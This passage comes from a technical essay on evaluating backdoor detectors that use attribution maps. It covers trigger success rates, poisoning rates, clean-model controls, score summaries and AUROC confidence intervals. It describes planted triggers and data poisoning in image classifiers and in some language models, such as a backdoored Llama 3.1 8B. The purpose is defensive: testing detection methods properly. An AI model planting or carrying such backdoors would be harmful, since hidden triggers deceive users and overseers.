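Accuracy on triggered images cannot replace the attack success rate, because a trigger that scrambled the predictions would lower accuracy without producing the attacker's label. Denain and Steinhardt's report of near-zero accuracy on such images therefore doesn't establish that their triggers produce that label. Accuracy on clean images matters too, since a network that has lost much of it may give strange maps for every input. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a drop of 2.9 percentage points in clean-image accuracy for a network with 12 planted triggers.

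Researchers often leave out a backdoor defence's attack success rate or clean accuracy. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. The papers reported an attack success rate for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%.

### Triggered images that keep their correct label

Even a working trigger fails on some images. If $s$ is the attack success rate, $A_1$ the AUROC for triggered images on which the backdoor works and $A_0$ the AUROC for those on which it fails, then the AUROC for all triggered images is

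$$A = s\,A_1 + (1-s)\,A_0$$

because AUROC is an average over the abnormal images. One of the triggers that Casper and colleagues planted is a green star, which works on 98% of images. Another is the presence of a fork, which makes the network answer "cicada" only 30.8% of the time. Suppose that a score recognises every successful attack and is at chance on the failures. Its AUROC over all triggered images would be 0.99 for the star and 0.65 for the fork.

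If the test set includes triggered images on which the backdoor fails, the AUROC measures how well the score recognises images that contain the trigger. If it leaves them out, the AUROC covers only images on which the backdoor acts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* leaves such failures out of its tests on language models and states how many samples remain. For one weakly trained backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, only 48% of triggered prompts produced the planted response, and the AUROC on those samples was 0.987. If the other 52% scored like ordinary prompts, the AUROC for all triggered prompts would be about 0.73. Both numbers are legitimate, but readers need the 48% figure to know that the 0.987 covers only about half of the triggered prompts.

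For attribution maps, leaving out images on which the trigger fails seems the better default, because a map is supposed to reflect what the network did with the image. But a trigger probably works most easily on images whose real subject is small or unclear, so the remaining triggered images may differ in content from the normal ones. The tester can avoid this by also removing the untriggered version of each excluded image.

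### Varying the trigger and the poisoning rate

A visible patch is close to the best case for an attribution map, which is meant to show where in the image the evidence lies. The 12 triggers from Casper and colleagues cover a wider range. Four are patches, such as a smiley or a strawberry. Four are styles, such as elephant skin or wood grain, applied to the whole image. The last four are natural objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. A style has no single location for a map to mark, and a natural object can be an ordinary part of the scene, like a fork on a plate. However, Casper and colleagues tested attribution methods only on the patches.

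The size and position of a patch also matter. Their patches measure 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 8% of the area. Such a patch spans four cells each way on a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid, whereas a 16-pixel patch would fill only one cell. A highlighted patch changes the map a lot in an empty corner, where a normal map is dark, but on top of the main object it may only brighten an already bright area. Results from a fixed corner are therefore weak evidence about other positions.

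Visibility can vary continuously. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, mix the trigger $v$ with the original pixels $x$ inside the trigger's area:

$$\alpha v + (1-\alpha)x$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the trigger is fully opaque, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is absent. They also use an attack that makes a different, invisible trigger for each image. The attack success rate must be measured separately for each trigger size, position and visibility, because otherwise a falling AUROC could mean either that the maps fail to reveal a faint trigger or that the faint trigger no longer works.

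Being hard to see is only one kind of stealth. Abad and colleagues point out that the WaNet attack is hard to notice in the image but not in the network's internal activations, while the reverse is true of Adap-Blend. Only 9 of the 183 papers they reviewed report any measure of stealth, and most of the attacks in those papers use visible triggers.

Results for other detectors give an idea of how badly a success can transfer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* rates each defence by

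$$\frac{1 + \text{drop in attack success} - \text{loss of clean accuracy}}{2}$$

so that 0.5 means no net benefit. On CIFAR-10, a detector called STRIP, which perturbs an input and measures how uncertain the predictions are, gets 0.975 against one attack (TrojanNN) and 0.500 against WaNet, which warps the image. Someone who had tested only the first attack would have considered the problem nearly solved. Simple triggers should stay in the test all the same. Abad and colleagues found that one defence left the old BadNets patch attack with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

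The poisoning rate, the share of training images that carry the trigger, varies widely between studies. Casper and colleagues poisoned one image in 3,000 for each patch or style. Half of the backdoored networks in the audit had rates of 30% to 50%, roughly a thousand times higher. The most common rates in the review are 1% and 5%. A sensible test would include one of these two, to allow comparison with other work, and at least one much lower rate.

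Low poisoning rates can distort the comparison because they weaken the attack. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, the best method that handles inputs one at a time has an average defence rating of 0.93 at 5% poisoning and 0.63 at 0.1%. Part of that fall may come from backdoors that hardly worked, because no defence can score above $(1+s)/2$ if the backdoor works on only a share $s$ of images before any defence is applied. An AUROC computed only on successful attacks does not have this ceiling.

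Randomness in training also affects the results. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate after the defence fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. It is therefore safer to plant each trigger in several networks than in one.

### How the images alone can raise the AUROC

A trigger adds edges and contrast, so it can change the map of any network, clean or backdoored. Adebayo and colleagues measured this effect on a dog-breed task with a text tag as the cue. They scored how similar each map was to an ideal map that marks only the tag. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones, by their estimate, score below 0.1. Maps from networks that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method, while maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.73 to 0.81. For the plain gradient, the normal network's maps were closer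 to the ideal (0.76) than those of the network that relied on the tag (0.71). A person looking at either map would probably conclude that the network relied on the tag.

That paper's broader conclusion, that explanations don't help with cues the user doesn't know about, is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) finds that explanations contain significant information about whether a model relies on a spurious cue. But this result is about telling faulty models from normal ones, and a normal model can still produce a map that highlights the tag.

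The audit's anomaly score offers some protection here because it compares the tested map with reference maps of the same triggered image. If the trigger lights up in every clean network's map, it also lights up in the reference maps. A score taken from one network's map alone, such as its total brightness, lacks this protection. Softening the trigger's outline also helps. Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of their patches so that the network could not learn to associate sharp edges with the attack.

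The other problem is image content, as with the audit's spaniels and its harmonicas with faces. Even a score that divides by the disagreement among reference models can vary with content. Suppose a network's maps are 0.03 further from the reference maps than the reference maps are from each other on every image, for a reason unrelated to the fault. Where the reference maps are 0.30 apart, the anomaly score is 0.33/0.30 = 1.1. Where they are only 0.10 apart, it is 0.13/0.10 = 1.3. If clean networks agree more closely on harmonicas than on most photographs, harmonicas will score higher.

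Closer comparison groups reduce the problem. For the harmonicas, one normal group could be harmonicas without a face, which keeps the object the same. Another could be photographs that contain faces but come from classes that lost little accuracy, so that faces appear in both groups. For the missing spaniel, the obvious comparison is with other breeds of dog.

### The same images with a clean model

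A direct way to measure what the images contribute is to repeat the whole test with a clean network in place of the faulty one. With the audit's 12 reference models, it would go like this:

1. Take one clean network out of the reference set, leaving 11.
2. Score all the images with that clean network against the 11, and compute the AUROC.
3. Score the same images with the faulty network against the same 11, and compute its AUROC.
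4. Repeat with each of the other clean networks left out in turn.

Running the same test on the clean networks requires no new training or maps, since the audit already computes a map of every image for all 12 networks. A clean network has no fault, so if its AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than sampling error, the difference is due to the images. If the faulty network reaches 0.95 and the clean ones stay near 0.5, neither added edges nor a different subject alone can explain the result. If the clean networks also reach 0.95, the test provides no evidence that the maps reveal the fault.

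If the clean network's AUROC is 0.90 and the faulty network's is 0.95, the difference of 0.05 should not be taken as the fault's effect. AUROC cannot exceed 1, and differences between the images already raise it to 0.90 without the fault, which leaves little room for an increase. It is better to choose comparison images more like the test images until the clean network's AUROC falls to about 0.5.

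This control is based on reasoning, and neither Denain and Steinhardt nor Adebayo and colleagues report such an AUROC. The nearest published equivalents are the normal networks' maps of tagged images and the clean world models given inputs with the trigger. Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed don't even discuss the simpler question of what a defence does to a model with no backdoor.

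A clean network is an incomplete control for the audit's score. Its maps are on average as far from the reference maps as these are from one another, whatever the image shows, so its AUROC will usually be close to 0.5. It lacks the small general shift that gave the harmonicas 1.3 in the example above. To check whether such a shift explains a result, the tester can also use a network with a different fault. The audit's network without backpacks was trained on spaniels. If it also gives an AUROC of about 0.8 for spaniels against other photographs, the missing class does not explain the result from the network trained without spaniels.

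### Pairs with and without the trigger

For a patch or style trigger, the simplest way to match content is to use each photograph twice, once with the trigger and once without. Pairing doesn't remove the effect of the trigger's own edges, so the clean-model control is still necessary. Pairing is impossible for a missing class and difficult for a natural object such as a fork, which someone would have to edit out of the photograph.

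Pairs also make it possible to compute the share of photographs that score higher with the trigger than without it, which is different from the AUROC. Suppose three photographs score 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 without the trigger and 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 with it. The triggered version scores higher in all three pairs, which means that the map responds to the trigger. The AUROC is only 6/9 = 0.67, because it also compares each triggered photograph with the other two clean ones. The AUROC is the relevant figure for an alarm, since a defender who receives a suspicious photograph does not have the clean version. Pairing also affects the variance of the AUROC, so the confidence interval has to account for it.

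A stricter design puts a patch in both groups. The normal images could carry a harmless sticker of the same size and contrast as the trigger, so that only the network's response to the trigger separates the groups. Some backdoors allow a closer match, with the trigger itself in both groups. In the network of Casper and colleagues, a green star causes the network to classify a wallet as an orangutan but should not affect other objects, because the researchers also trained on images of other classes with the star and the correct label. A tester can compare wallets with the star to other objects with the star, and run the same images through a clean network to check whether the difference in subject alone separates them.

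*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows why it is worth including controls where the trigger is present but harmless. The paper traces a language model's backdoor to the training examples responsible for it, and its data includes such controls. One method, which compares internal representations, selected these controls at a rate of 0.212, against 0.102 for random selection, so it was apparently responding to the trigger rather than the backdoor.

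### Baselines that use no attribution map

Attribution maps are worth computing only if they do better than a method that needs less compute. An edge detector is a good first baseline because it responds to sharp outlines without using the network, and most of the 16 attribution methods that Casper and colleagues tried struggled to beat one at marking the trigger. For input detection, the score can be the image's total edge strength. The audit's ratio would not work because an edge map is the same for every network, so all the distances would be zero.

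An even simpler baseline uses only the raw pixels. If the trigger is a yellow square, the tester can count the yellow pixels in each image. If that count has a high AUROC, the test images are easy to separate without any knowledge of the network, and a high AUROC for the attribution maps is less impressive. It doesn't invalidate the maps, because the tester can use them without knowing the trigger's colour in advance.

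The network's confidence in its answer is a third option. It may be unusually high on triggered images and unusually low on out-of-distribution ones, so the tester has to decide beforehand, for each kind of input, whether high or low confidence counts as suspicious.

Any method that requires reference models should also beat a comparison of labels. Give an image 1 if the suspect network disagrees with the majority of the clean ones, and 0 otherwise. For such a yes-or-no score,

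$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{2}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. If the networks disagree on 97% of triggered images and 15% of clean ones, this gives 0.91 without a single map. For backdoors, that is a demanding baseline.

### Separate images for tuning

Building a map-based detector requires choosing the attribution method, the layer, the distance between maps, and the direction of the score. Trying all the options on the test images and reporting the best result inflates the AUROC. With 40 normal and 40 abnormal images, the AUROC of a useless score has a standard deviation of about 0.065. The best of seven independent useless scores, one for each caricature layer in the audit, would average about 0.59. Denain and Steinhardt avoid this inflation by reporting all seven layers, but a reader who picks the best layer for each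 fault reintroduces it.

The remedy is to make every choice on one set of images and compute the AUROC once on another. Both versions of a photograph, and any near-duplicates, should be in the same set. It is even better to reserve some triggers for the test, because a defender will not know the attacker's trigger. For example, a detector tuned on smiley and star triggers should be tested on a strawberry or, better, elephant skin.

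The cut-off also needs to be chosen carefully. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* computes its defence rating at the cut-off that gives each detector its highest rating. A user without labelled attacks could not find this cut-off. For actual use, the paper suggests setting the cut-off from trusted data, for instance so that the detector flags 5% of that data.

Baselines should be tuned as much as the new method. Abad and colleagues recommend this, along with tuning on more than one dataset. In their own experiments they left every defence at its default settings, and they concede that this probably made several look worse than they are.

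## Turning a map into one score per input

An AUROC for input detection needs one number per image, but the map of a 224 by 224 image has 50,176, so the tester has to summarise them. The AUROC then measures the map and the summary together. Denain and Steinhardt scored the caricatures from layer (4,2,3) of one backdoored network three times, changing only the network inside LPIPS, and got an AUROC of 0.90 with AlexNet, 0.98 with VGG and 0.63 with SqueezeNet. With SqueezeNet alone, they would have concluded that the trigger hardly affects these caricatures. A poor AUROC can therefore result from the summary rather than the map. A high one is less ambiguous, because a summary can only pick up differences that exist between the maps.

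### Families of summary

Let $M_i$ be the attribution of pixel $i$, and let $p_i = |M_i| / \sum_j |M_j|$ be its share of the total. The tested network produces the map $z$ for the tested image and the maps $t_j$ for trusted images. Clean reference models produce the maps $z_i$ for the tested image, and $d$ is a distance between maps.

| Summary | Formula | What the tester needs | Typical failure |
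|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to reference models' maps | mean $d(z, z_i)$ divided by mean $d(z_i, z_j)$ | Several clean networks | Flags harmless differences between networks |
| Distance to the same model's maps | $\min_j d(z, t_j)$ | Trusted images | Depends on where the object is in the picture |
| Total magnitude | $\sum_i \lvert M_i \rvert$ | The map only | Ignores where the attribution is |
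| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ | The map only | Misses a bright spot that has moved |
| Share in the top 1% of pixels | sum of the largest 1% of the $p_i$ | The map only | High for any small object |
| Largest hot region | pixels in the largest connected group with $\lvert M_i \rvert > \tau$ | The map and a threshold $\tau$ | Changes abruptly with $\tau$ |
| Trained classifier | estimated probability that $z$ is abnormal | Labelled normal and abnormal maps | Misses anomalies unlike its examples |

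Reference models have the advantage that all the maps show the same photograph, but the distance between maps is hard to interpret without a baseline. Adebayo and colleagues compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. On images without the tag, they compared a network that relied on the tag with a normal one. The similarity was 0.32 to 0.42 for the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), roughly what their own rule of thumb calls weak. They still conclude that such maps would not alert a user. Judging this conclusion requires knowing how similar the maps of two normal networks are. If they also score 0.4, the maps reveal nothing about the fault, but if they score 0.9, the maps reveal a lot. The denominator of the audit's ratio provides this baseline.

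The distance can also be too insensitive to differences between maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* includes artificial maps that put all their weight on a stripe for one network and on the object for another. The SSIM between these maps is 0.99, probably because both are mostly empty.

A defender with a single network can compare the network's map of a suspicious image with its maps of trusted images. But if the stop sign is on the left in one picture and on the right in another, the pixel-by-pixel distance between their maps is large even when nothing is wrong. It helps to compare only images with the same predicted class, or to compare statistics of the maps, such as entropy, instead of pixels.

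*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) also compares maps from one network, but across classes. It takes clean images, makes a map for every possible label, and looks for a label whose maps stand out, since the attacker may have chosen that label. This method tests models and doesn't score individual images, but its statistics could be used for images too. One is the total magnitude. Another is the sum of the absolute values of $\nabla^2 M$, which is low when the attribution changes gradually from pixel to pixel. A third should be low when the same pixels are hot in the maps of many images. It marks each pixel as hot or cold and combines the maps with an exclusive-or, which counts the pixels that are hot in an odd number of maps. As printed, the formula only works for an even number of maps, because with three identical maps, for example, it counts every hot pixel.

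Entropy is a common measure of a map's complexity. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for computer vision, describes a good map as one with low entropy because it focuses on a few areas. Entropy may be unreliable as an anomaly score, however, because a map that neatly marks a trigger and a normal map of a bird against a clear sky both have low entropy.

A trained classifier can find differences between maps that no simple formula captures. For each of several cues, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* trains 100 networks that rely on the cue and 100 that don't. A classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from the maps of 70 networks in each, and is tested on the other 30. With Integrated Gradients maps on 3dshapes, a dataset of images of simple solid objects, its accuracy was between 98.7% and 100%. Accuracy was at least 98.4% even on images that lacked the cue and came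 from classes unrelated to it. On flat shapes (dSprites), overall accuracy was 72% to 83%. These figures are for detecting models rather than inputs. Each cue also had its own classifier, so the results don't show that a classifier trained on squares would recognise a network that relies on stripes. In input detection, the classifier might also learn the trigger's outline, which can appear in a clean network's map too.

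### Two small maps

Consider two maps of a 4 by 4 image:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&4&0&0\\4&4&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Two maps can have the same total magnitude but different entropy. Suppose a concentrated map has four pixels of magnitude 4, a diffuse map has sixteen pixels of magnitude 1, and all other pixels are zero. Both maps add up to 16. In the concentrated map, each of the four pixels has a 1/4 share of the total, so the entropy is $4 \times \tfrac14 \times 2 = 2$ bits. In the diffuse map, each of the sixteen pixels has a 1/16 share, so the entropy is $16 \times \tfrac1{16} \times 4 = 4$ bits. If every triggered image gave the concentrated map and every clean image gave the diffuse one, total magnitude would have an AUROC of 0.5, and entropy would have an AUROC of 1.0 with low values counted as abnormal.

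Entropy is not a better statistic than magnitude, because it ignores scale. Doubling every value in the diffuse map raises its magnitude to 32 but leaves its entropy at 4 bits. Neither statistic changes if the bright block moves to the opposite corner, although a shift of this kind, from the lettering to the Post-it, reveals the backdoor in the stop-sign example. A distance to reference maps does detect the move. The absolute differences between the maps before and after it add up to 32, the maximum for two nonnegative maps that each total 16.

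### Settings that change the score

Even with the summary fixed, the tester has to make several choices about the map itself.

The tester first has to choose which class each map explains. Adebayo and colleagues advise using the class that the cue accompanied in training. Someone looking for an unknown trigger doesn't know that class, but when a backdoor works, the network predicts it. With reference models, the tester also has to choose a class for the clean networks' maps. In the audit, each map explains its own network's prediction. Using the suspect network's prediction for every map would keep the maps from differing merely because the networks predicted different labels. But a clean network may detect little evidence for "speed limit" in a stop sign, and its map could be mostly noise.

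A map can explain either a class's score before softmax or its probability after softmax. A probability can rise just because other classes' scores fall, so Huang and colleagues remove the softmax. Yang and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the method. Integrated Gradients and similar methods marked triggers better when they explained scores, while methods like Grad-CAM did better with probabilities. The difference shrank as the number of classes grew.

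The choice between signed and absolute values also matters. In the same benchmark, taking absolute values consistently helped gradient maps on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs, but made hardly any difference to Grad-CAM. It helped relatives of Integrated Gradients less when the images were darker. These results concern trigger highlighting, and an image-level score may respond differently. For Integrated Gradients, summing the signed values is pointless because the sum is just the change in output from the baseline to the image, which can be computed without a map.

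Software often divides each map by its largest value before drawing it, which erases magnitude. The diffuse 4 by 4 map and its doubled version, for example, become identical. The normalised values sum to 4 for the concentrated map and 16 for the diffuse one, but this sum now measures how spread out the attribution is. A tester who wants to measure magnitude has to save the raw values.

The choice of layer can matter more than anything else. For example, the audit's caricatures worked well for most backdoors only at layers near the output. For Grad-CAM, the layer also determines the map's resolution.

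The baseline image affects Integrated Gradients and similar methods. Yang and colleagues found that recomputing attributions from better-chosen baselines highlighted triggers better on all three datasets. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is small for dark pixels, so a dark photograph tends to get a small total whatever the network does. An anomaly score based on that total therefore partly measures brightness.

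Smoothing and resizing change every statistic that depends on concentration. For example, if a 4 by 4 map has one pixel with the value 4 in each quarter and zeros elsewhere, averaging each quarter produces a 2 by 2 map of ones. A diffuse map with the value 1 everywhere gives the same result. The number of values in the top 1% also depends on the map's size. It is about 500 pixels on a 224 by 224 map, roughly the area of a 22 by 22 patch, but only two cells on a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid.

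The tester has to decide before seeing the labels whether high or low scores count as suspicious, and for entropy the choice isn't obvious. A patch trigger should concentrate the map and lower its entropy, while an image unlike the training data might spread the attribution out and raise it. Huang and colleagues expect compact maps for the attacker's label, so they count only unusually low values as suspicious. With 40 images in each group, choosing the direction after seeing the labels would raise the average AUROC of a useless score from 0.50 to about 0.55.

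When abnormal maps could be either more concentrated or more diffuse than normal ones, the tester can score each input by $|H - m|$, where $H$ is the entropy of its map and $m$ is the median entropy of maps from some trusted images. Maps that are too concentrated or too diffuse then both score high. But if all abnormal maps deviate in the same direction, this score is weaker than plain entropy, because normal maps that deviate in the other direction also score high.

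### Scoring pixels instead of images

A pixel-level AUROC doesn't require reducing each map to one score. Each pixel is a case, scored by its attribution and labeled positive if it lies inside the trigger's mask. The AUROC is the probability that a random trigger pixel has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside the trigger. It can't measure false alarms on clean images, because they contain no trigger pixels.

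Pixel-level AUROC can easily overstate how well a map locates a small trigger, because the empty background provides tens of thousands of pixels that are easy to rank below it. For example, a 16 by 16 trigger in a 224 by 224 photograph of a dog covers 256 pixels and leaves 49,920 others. Suppose that 1,000 pixels on the dog have an attribution of 1, the trigger pixels have 0.5, and all the rest have 0. Each trigger pixel then scores higher than 48,920 of the 49,920 other pixels, which gives an AUROC of 0.98 even though the 1,000 highest values are all on the dog.

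Pixels are not independent cases either. A 14 by 14 Grad-CAM map contains 196 numbers, and enlarging it to 50,176 pixels adds no information. Even in a finer map, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. A confidence interval computed as if every pixel were a separate observation would be far too narrow, so the AUROC should be computed per image and averaged, with images as the separate observations.

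Overlap measures leave out most of the easy negatives. Yang and colleagues keep the share $k$ of pixels with the highest attribution, call this set $S^{(k)}$, and compare it with the set of trigger pixels $S^*$:

$$\text{trigger recall} = \frac{|S^{(k)} \cap S^*|}{|S^*|}$$

If $k$ equals the trigger's share of the image, the trigger recall of the dog map is 0. Recall depends heavily on $k$. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) illustrates its own overlap measure with a cut-off that keeps the top 40% of values, for an object that fills 20% of the image. That cut-off would be far too loose for a small trigger, since a random 40% of pixels would contain about 40% of the trigger.

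Correlation needs no cut-off. The tester correlates the attributions with a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. The correlation for the dog map is 0.24 because the trigger stands out from the background but not from the dog. Unlike AUROC, correlation depends on the size of the values, not only their order, so a few extreme pixels can dominate it.

*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) uses intersection over union, which is the area the detected region and the trigger share divided by the total area they cover together. The detected region is the smallest rectangle around all the edges that an edge detector finds in the map. One stray edge in a far corner can stretch that rectangle across the whole image, so here too a low value may come from the processing rather than the map.

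They also test whether the detected region affects the network's prediction. They replace its pixels with those of the original photograph and measure how often the network returns to the correct label, which they call the recovering rate. A third measure is the share of pixels that still differ from the original after the replacement. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 with a 20 by 20 trigger in the corner, the average intersection over union was only 0.16, but the recovering rate was 1.00. A 50 by 50 box containing the trigger would give the same two values, because it outlines the trigger poorly but replacing its pixels removes the whole trigger.

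### Whether a person would notice

Neither an image-level nor a pixel-level AUROC measures whether a person looking at the map would notice that anything is wrong. The results on 3dshapes suggest that a classifier can detect much that a person would miss. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* reports that the classifier was almost always right, although the maps of unrelated classes contained no obvious sign that a person could use. But this is the researchers' own impression, and they did not test it with other people.

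Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some got a warning about possible spurious cues. For a network that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had a warning. The only group that clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2, had a warning and used TCAV, a method that tests how much a network relies on concepts the user names.

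The paper concludes that none of the methods is effective for people without a warning. That is fair if "effective" means that people reject the faulty network, since unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale. But the maps did have some effect, because these participants gave the normal network a median of 4, and the paper marks the faulty network's lower rating as statistically significant. Participants rated whole networks, so the ratings don't directly show whether people can pick out abnormal images.

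*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) studies how a map's visual design affects people's judgements of whether it is well aligned with an object in the picture. The paper predicts that overlap measures will be good substitutes for these judgements where the alignment is unambiguous. But even if a map aligns perfectly with a Post-it, the viewer still has to realise that a Post-it should not affect the answer.

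In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision instead rated 60 gradient maps each for whether the map gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings are a poor guide to detection. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, warns that ranking explanation methods by people's opinions can reverse the order found by measuring performance.

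A direct test would use the same images as the numerical one. Participants would see one map at a time, in random order, with the photograph beside it, and rate from 1 to 5 how abnormal the map looks. These ratings are anomaly scores, so the tester can compute an AUROC for each participant. If the numerical score reached an AUROC of 0.95 and the participants averaged 0.60, the maps would be useful for an automatic alarm but not for a person inspecting them. The test should also include a group that has never seen the trigger, because the warning in Adebayo and colleagues' study gave participants knowledge that a real user would lack.

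## How many images are needed and how to give a confidence interval

Even when a tester chooses the images and the score carefully, the AUROC depends partly on chance in sampling the images, which matters a lot with 40 images per group, as in the 2022 audit. A tester needs to know which AUROC values a useless score could produce by chance, and how far the observed AUROC may be from the value that unlimited images would give.

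### The range that chance alone produces

Suppose that a score has nothing to do with the fault. Then any ordering of the images is as likely as any other, and the ranks of the $n_1$ abnormal images are a random draw from the numbers 1 to $N$, where $N = n_1 + n_0$ and $n_0$ is the number of normal images. A single random rank has variance $(N^2-1)/12$. For the sum $R$ of $n_1$ ranks drawn without replacement,

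$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = n_1\cdot\frac{N^2-1}{12}\cdot\frac{N-n_1}{N-1} = \frac{n_1 n_0 (N+1)}{12}$$

AUROC is $R$ minus a constant, divided by $n_1 n_0$, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{AUROC}) = \frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}$$

One image in each group is enough to check the formula. The AUROC is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4, which matches the formula's 3/12.

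With 40 images in each group, the AUROC of a useless score has a variance of 81/19,200 = 0.00422 and a standard deviation of 0.065. It therefore falls within 1.96 × 0.065 = 0.127 of 0.5, or between 0.37 and 0.63, in 95% of tests. The 1,600 pairs of images in the test are far from independent, because each image appears in 40 of them. If they were independent, the standard deviation would be only 0.0125.

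Denain and Steinhardt give the 95% range for this test as 0.4 to 0.6. Those limits are only 0.1/0.065 = 1.54 standard deviations from 0.5, so they cover about 88% of the scores a useless method would get. They would be 95% limits with 65 images per group. Denain and Steinhardt may have rounded the correct limits, 0.37 and 0.63, to one decimal place. The rounding would matter because they then counted the values between the rounded limits.

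The correction raises the count only slightly, from 82 to 88 of the 154 values in the printed table. The 82 values between 0.40 and 0.60 make up 53% of the total (the paper reports 54%), and the 88 between 0.37 and 0.63 make up 57%. The second count excludes one value printed as 0.37 and one printed as 0.63, which fall just outside the unrounded limits. Of the six added values, five are for missing classes and one is for a spurious cue. With the wider range, all four attribution methods are indistinguishable from chance for the network trained without academic gowns, as they already were for the one trained without backpacks.

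An AUROC inside the range expected by chance doesn't show that the score is useless. With 40 images per group, a method with a true AUROC of 0.60 scores above 0.63, the top of that range, only about a third of the time, compared with about 89% of the time for a method with a true AUROC of 0.70. Detecting a true AUROC of 0.60 with 80% probability takes about 130 images per group.

The formula also assumes that normal and abnormal scores have the same distribution, which is a stronger condition than an AUROC of 0.5. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (Nowak, Pauly and Brunner, 2022) points out that two bell curves with the same centre but different widths also give 0.5, and the variance of the estimated AUROC is then different. In an extreme case, all the normal maps have nearly the same score, and half of the abnormal ones score far above it and half far below. The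 AUROC is then the share of abnormal images that score above the normal ones. With 40 abnormal images, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25/40} = 0.079$, so the 95% range widens to 0.35–0.65. Scores could split this way if some triggers concentrate the attribution map and others diffuse it.

Some tests don't require equal distributions. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) takes as its null hypothesis that the AUROC is 0.5, rather than that the distributions are equal. In simulations by Nowak and colleagues, the traditional test reported a difference too often when the larger group had the less variable scores, and too rarely in the opposite case. A t-test with a variance estimate that allows for unequal distributions kept the error rate much closer to the intended 5%.

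### The interval around an observed AUROC

The chance range is centred on 0.5 and depends only on the number of images. A confidence interval is centred on or near the observed AUROC and gives the true values compatible with that observation. An observed AUROC of 0.70 lies outside the chance range, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true value could still be well below 0.70.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out a simple standard error for radiologists who rate scans as more or less suspicious. For an AUROC of $A$,

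$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random abnormal images both score higher than one random normal image. $Q_2$ is the probability that one random abnormal image scores higher than both of two random normal images. The expressions in $A$ are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions. At $A = 0.5$ the formula reduces to the null variance derived above.

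For $A = 0.70$ with 40 images in each class, $Q_1 = 0.7/1.3 = 0.5385$, $Q_2 = 0.98/1.7 = 0.5765$ and $A^2 = 0.49$. The numerator is 0.21 + 39 × 0.0485 + 39 × 0.0865 = 5.47. Dividing by 1,600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0585, so the 95% interval is 0.70 ± 0.115, or 0.585 to 0.815.

So a tester who observes 0.70 can rule out a useless score and a nearly perfect one, but not much else. At this sample size, the interval's lower limit is above the audit's threshold of 0.70 only when the observed value is about 0.80 or higher. Of the 49 values above 0.70 in the audit's table, 12 have intervals that extend below 0.70.

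#### Choosing the sample size

The same formula gives the number of images needed for a desired precision. These are the images per group for a 95% interval of the stated half-width:

| Expected AUROC | ±0.10 | ±0.05 | ±0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 257 | 1,025 |
| 0.6 | 62 | 245 | 976 |
| 0.7 | 53 | 208 | 830 |
| 0.8 | 39 | 151 | 602 |
| 0.9 | 21 | 79 | 314 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many images. Abnormal images, such as photographs of harmonicas that also contain a face, are often scarce, while normal ones are easy to get. But adding only normal images narrows the interval by a limited amount. With 40 images of each kind, the interval around an AUROC of 0.70 is ±0.115. Increasing the normal images to 1,000 narrows it to ±0.092, and no number of them could bring it below ±0.091.

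Hanley and McNeil tried several distributions for the scores and found that the standard error depended almost entirely on the AUROC. However, Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, warns that sample size projections are very sensitive to assumptions about the variance and derives bounds for them. Both can be right, since Hanley and McNeil tried only smooth distributions. If the normal images have nearly identical scores, with 70% of the abnormal scores above them and 30% below, the AUROC is just the share above, and a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.05 requires 323 abnormal images instead of 208. A pilot test with a few dozen images would show whether the scores follow a similar pattern.

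### DeLong's method and the bootstrap

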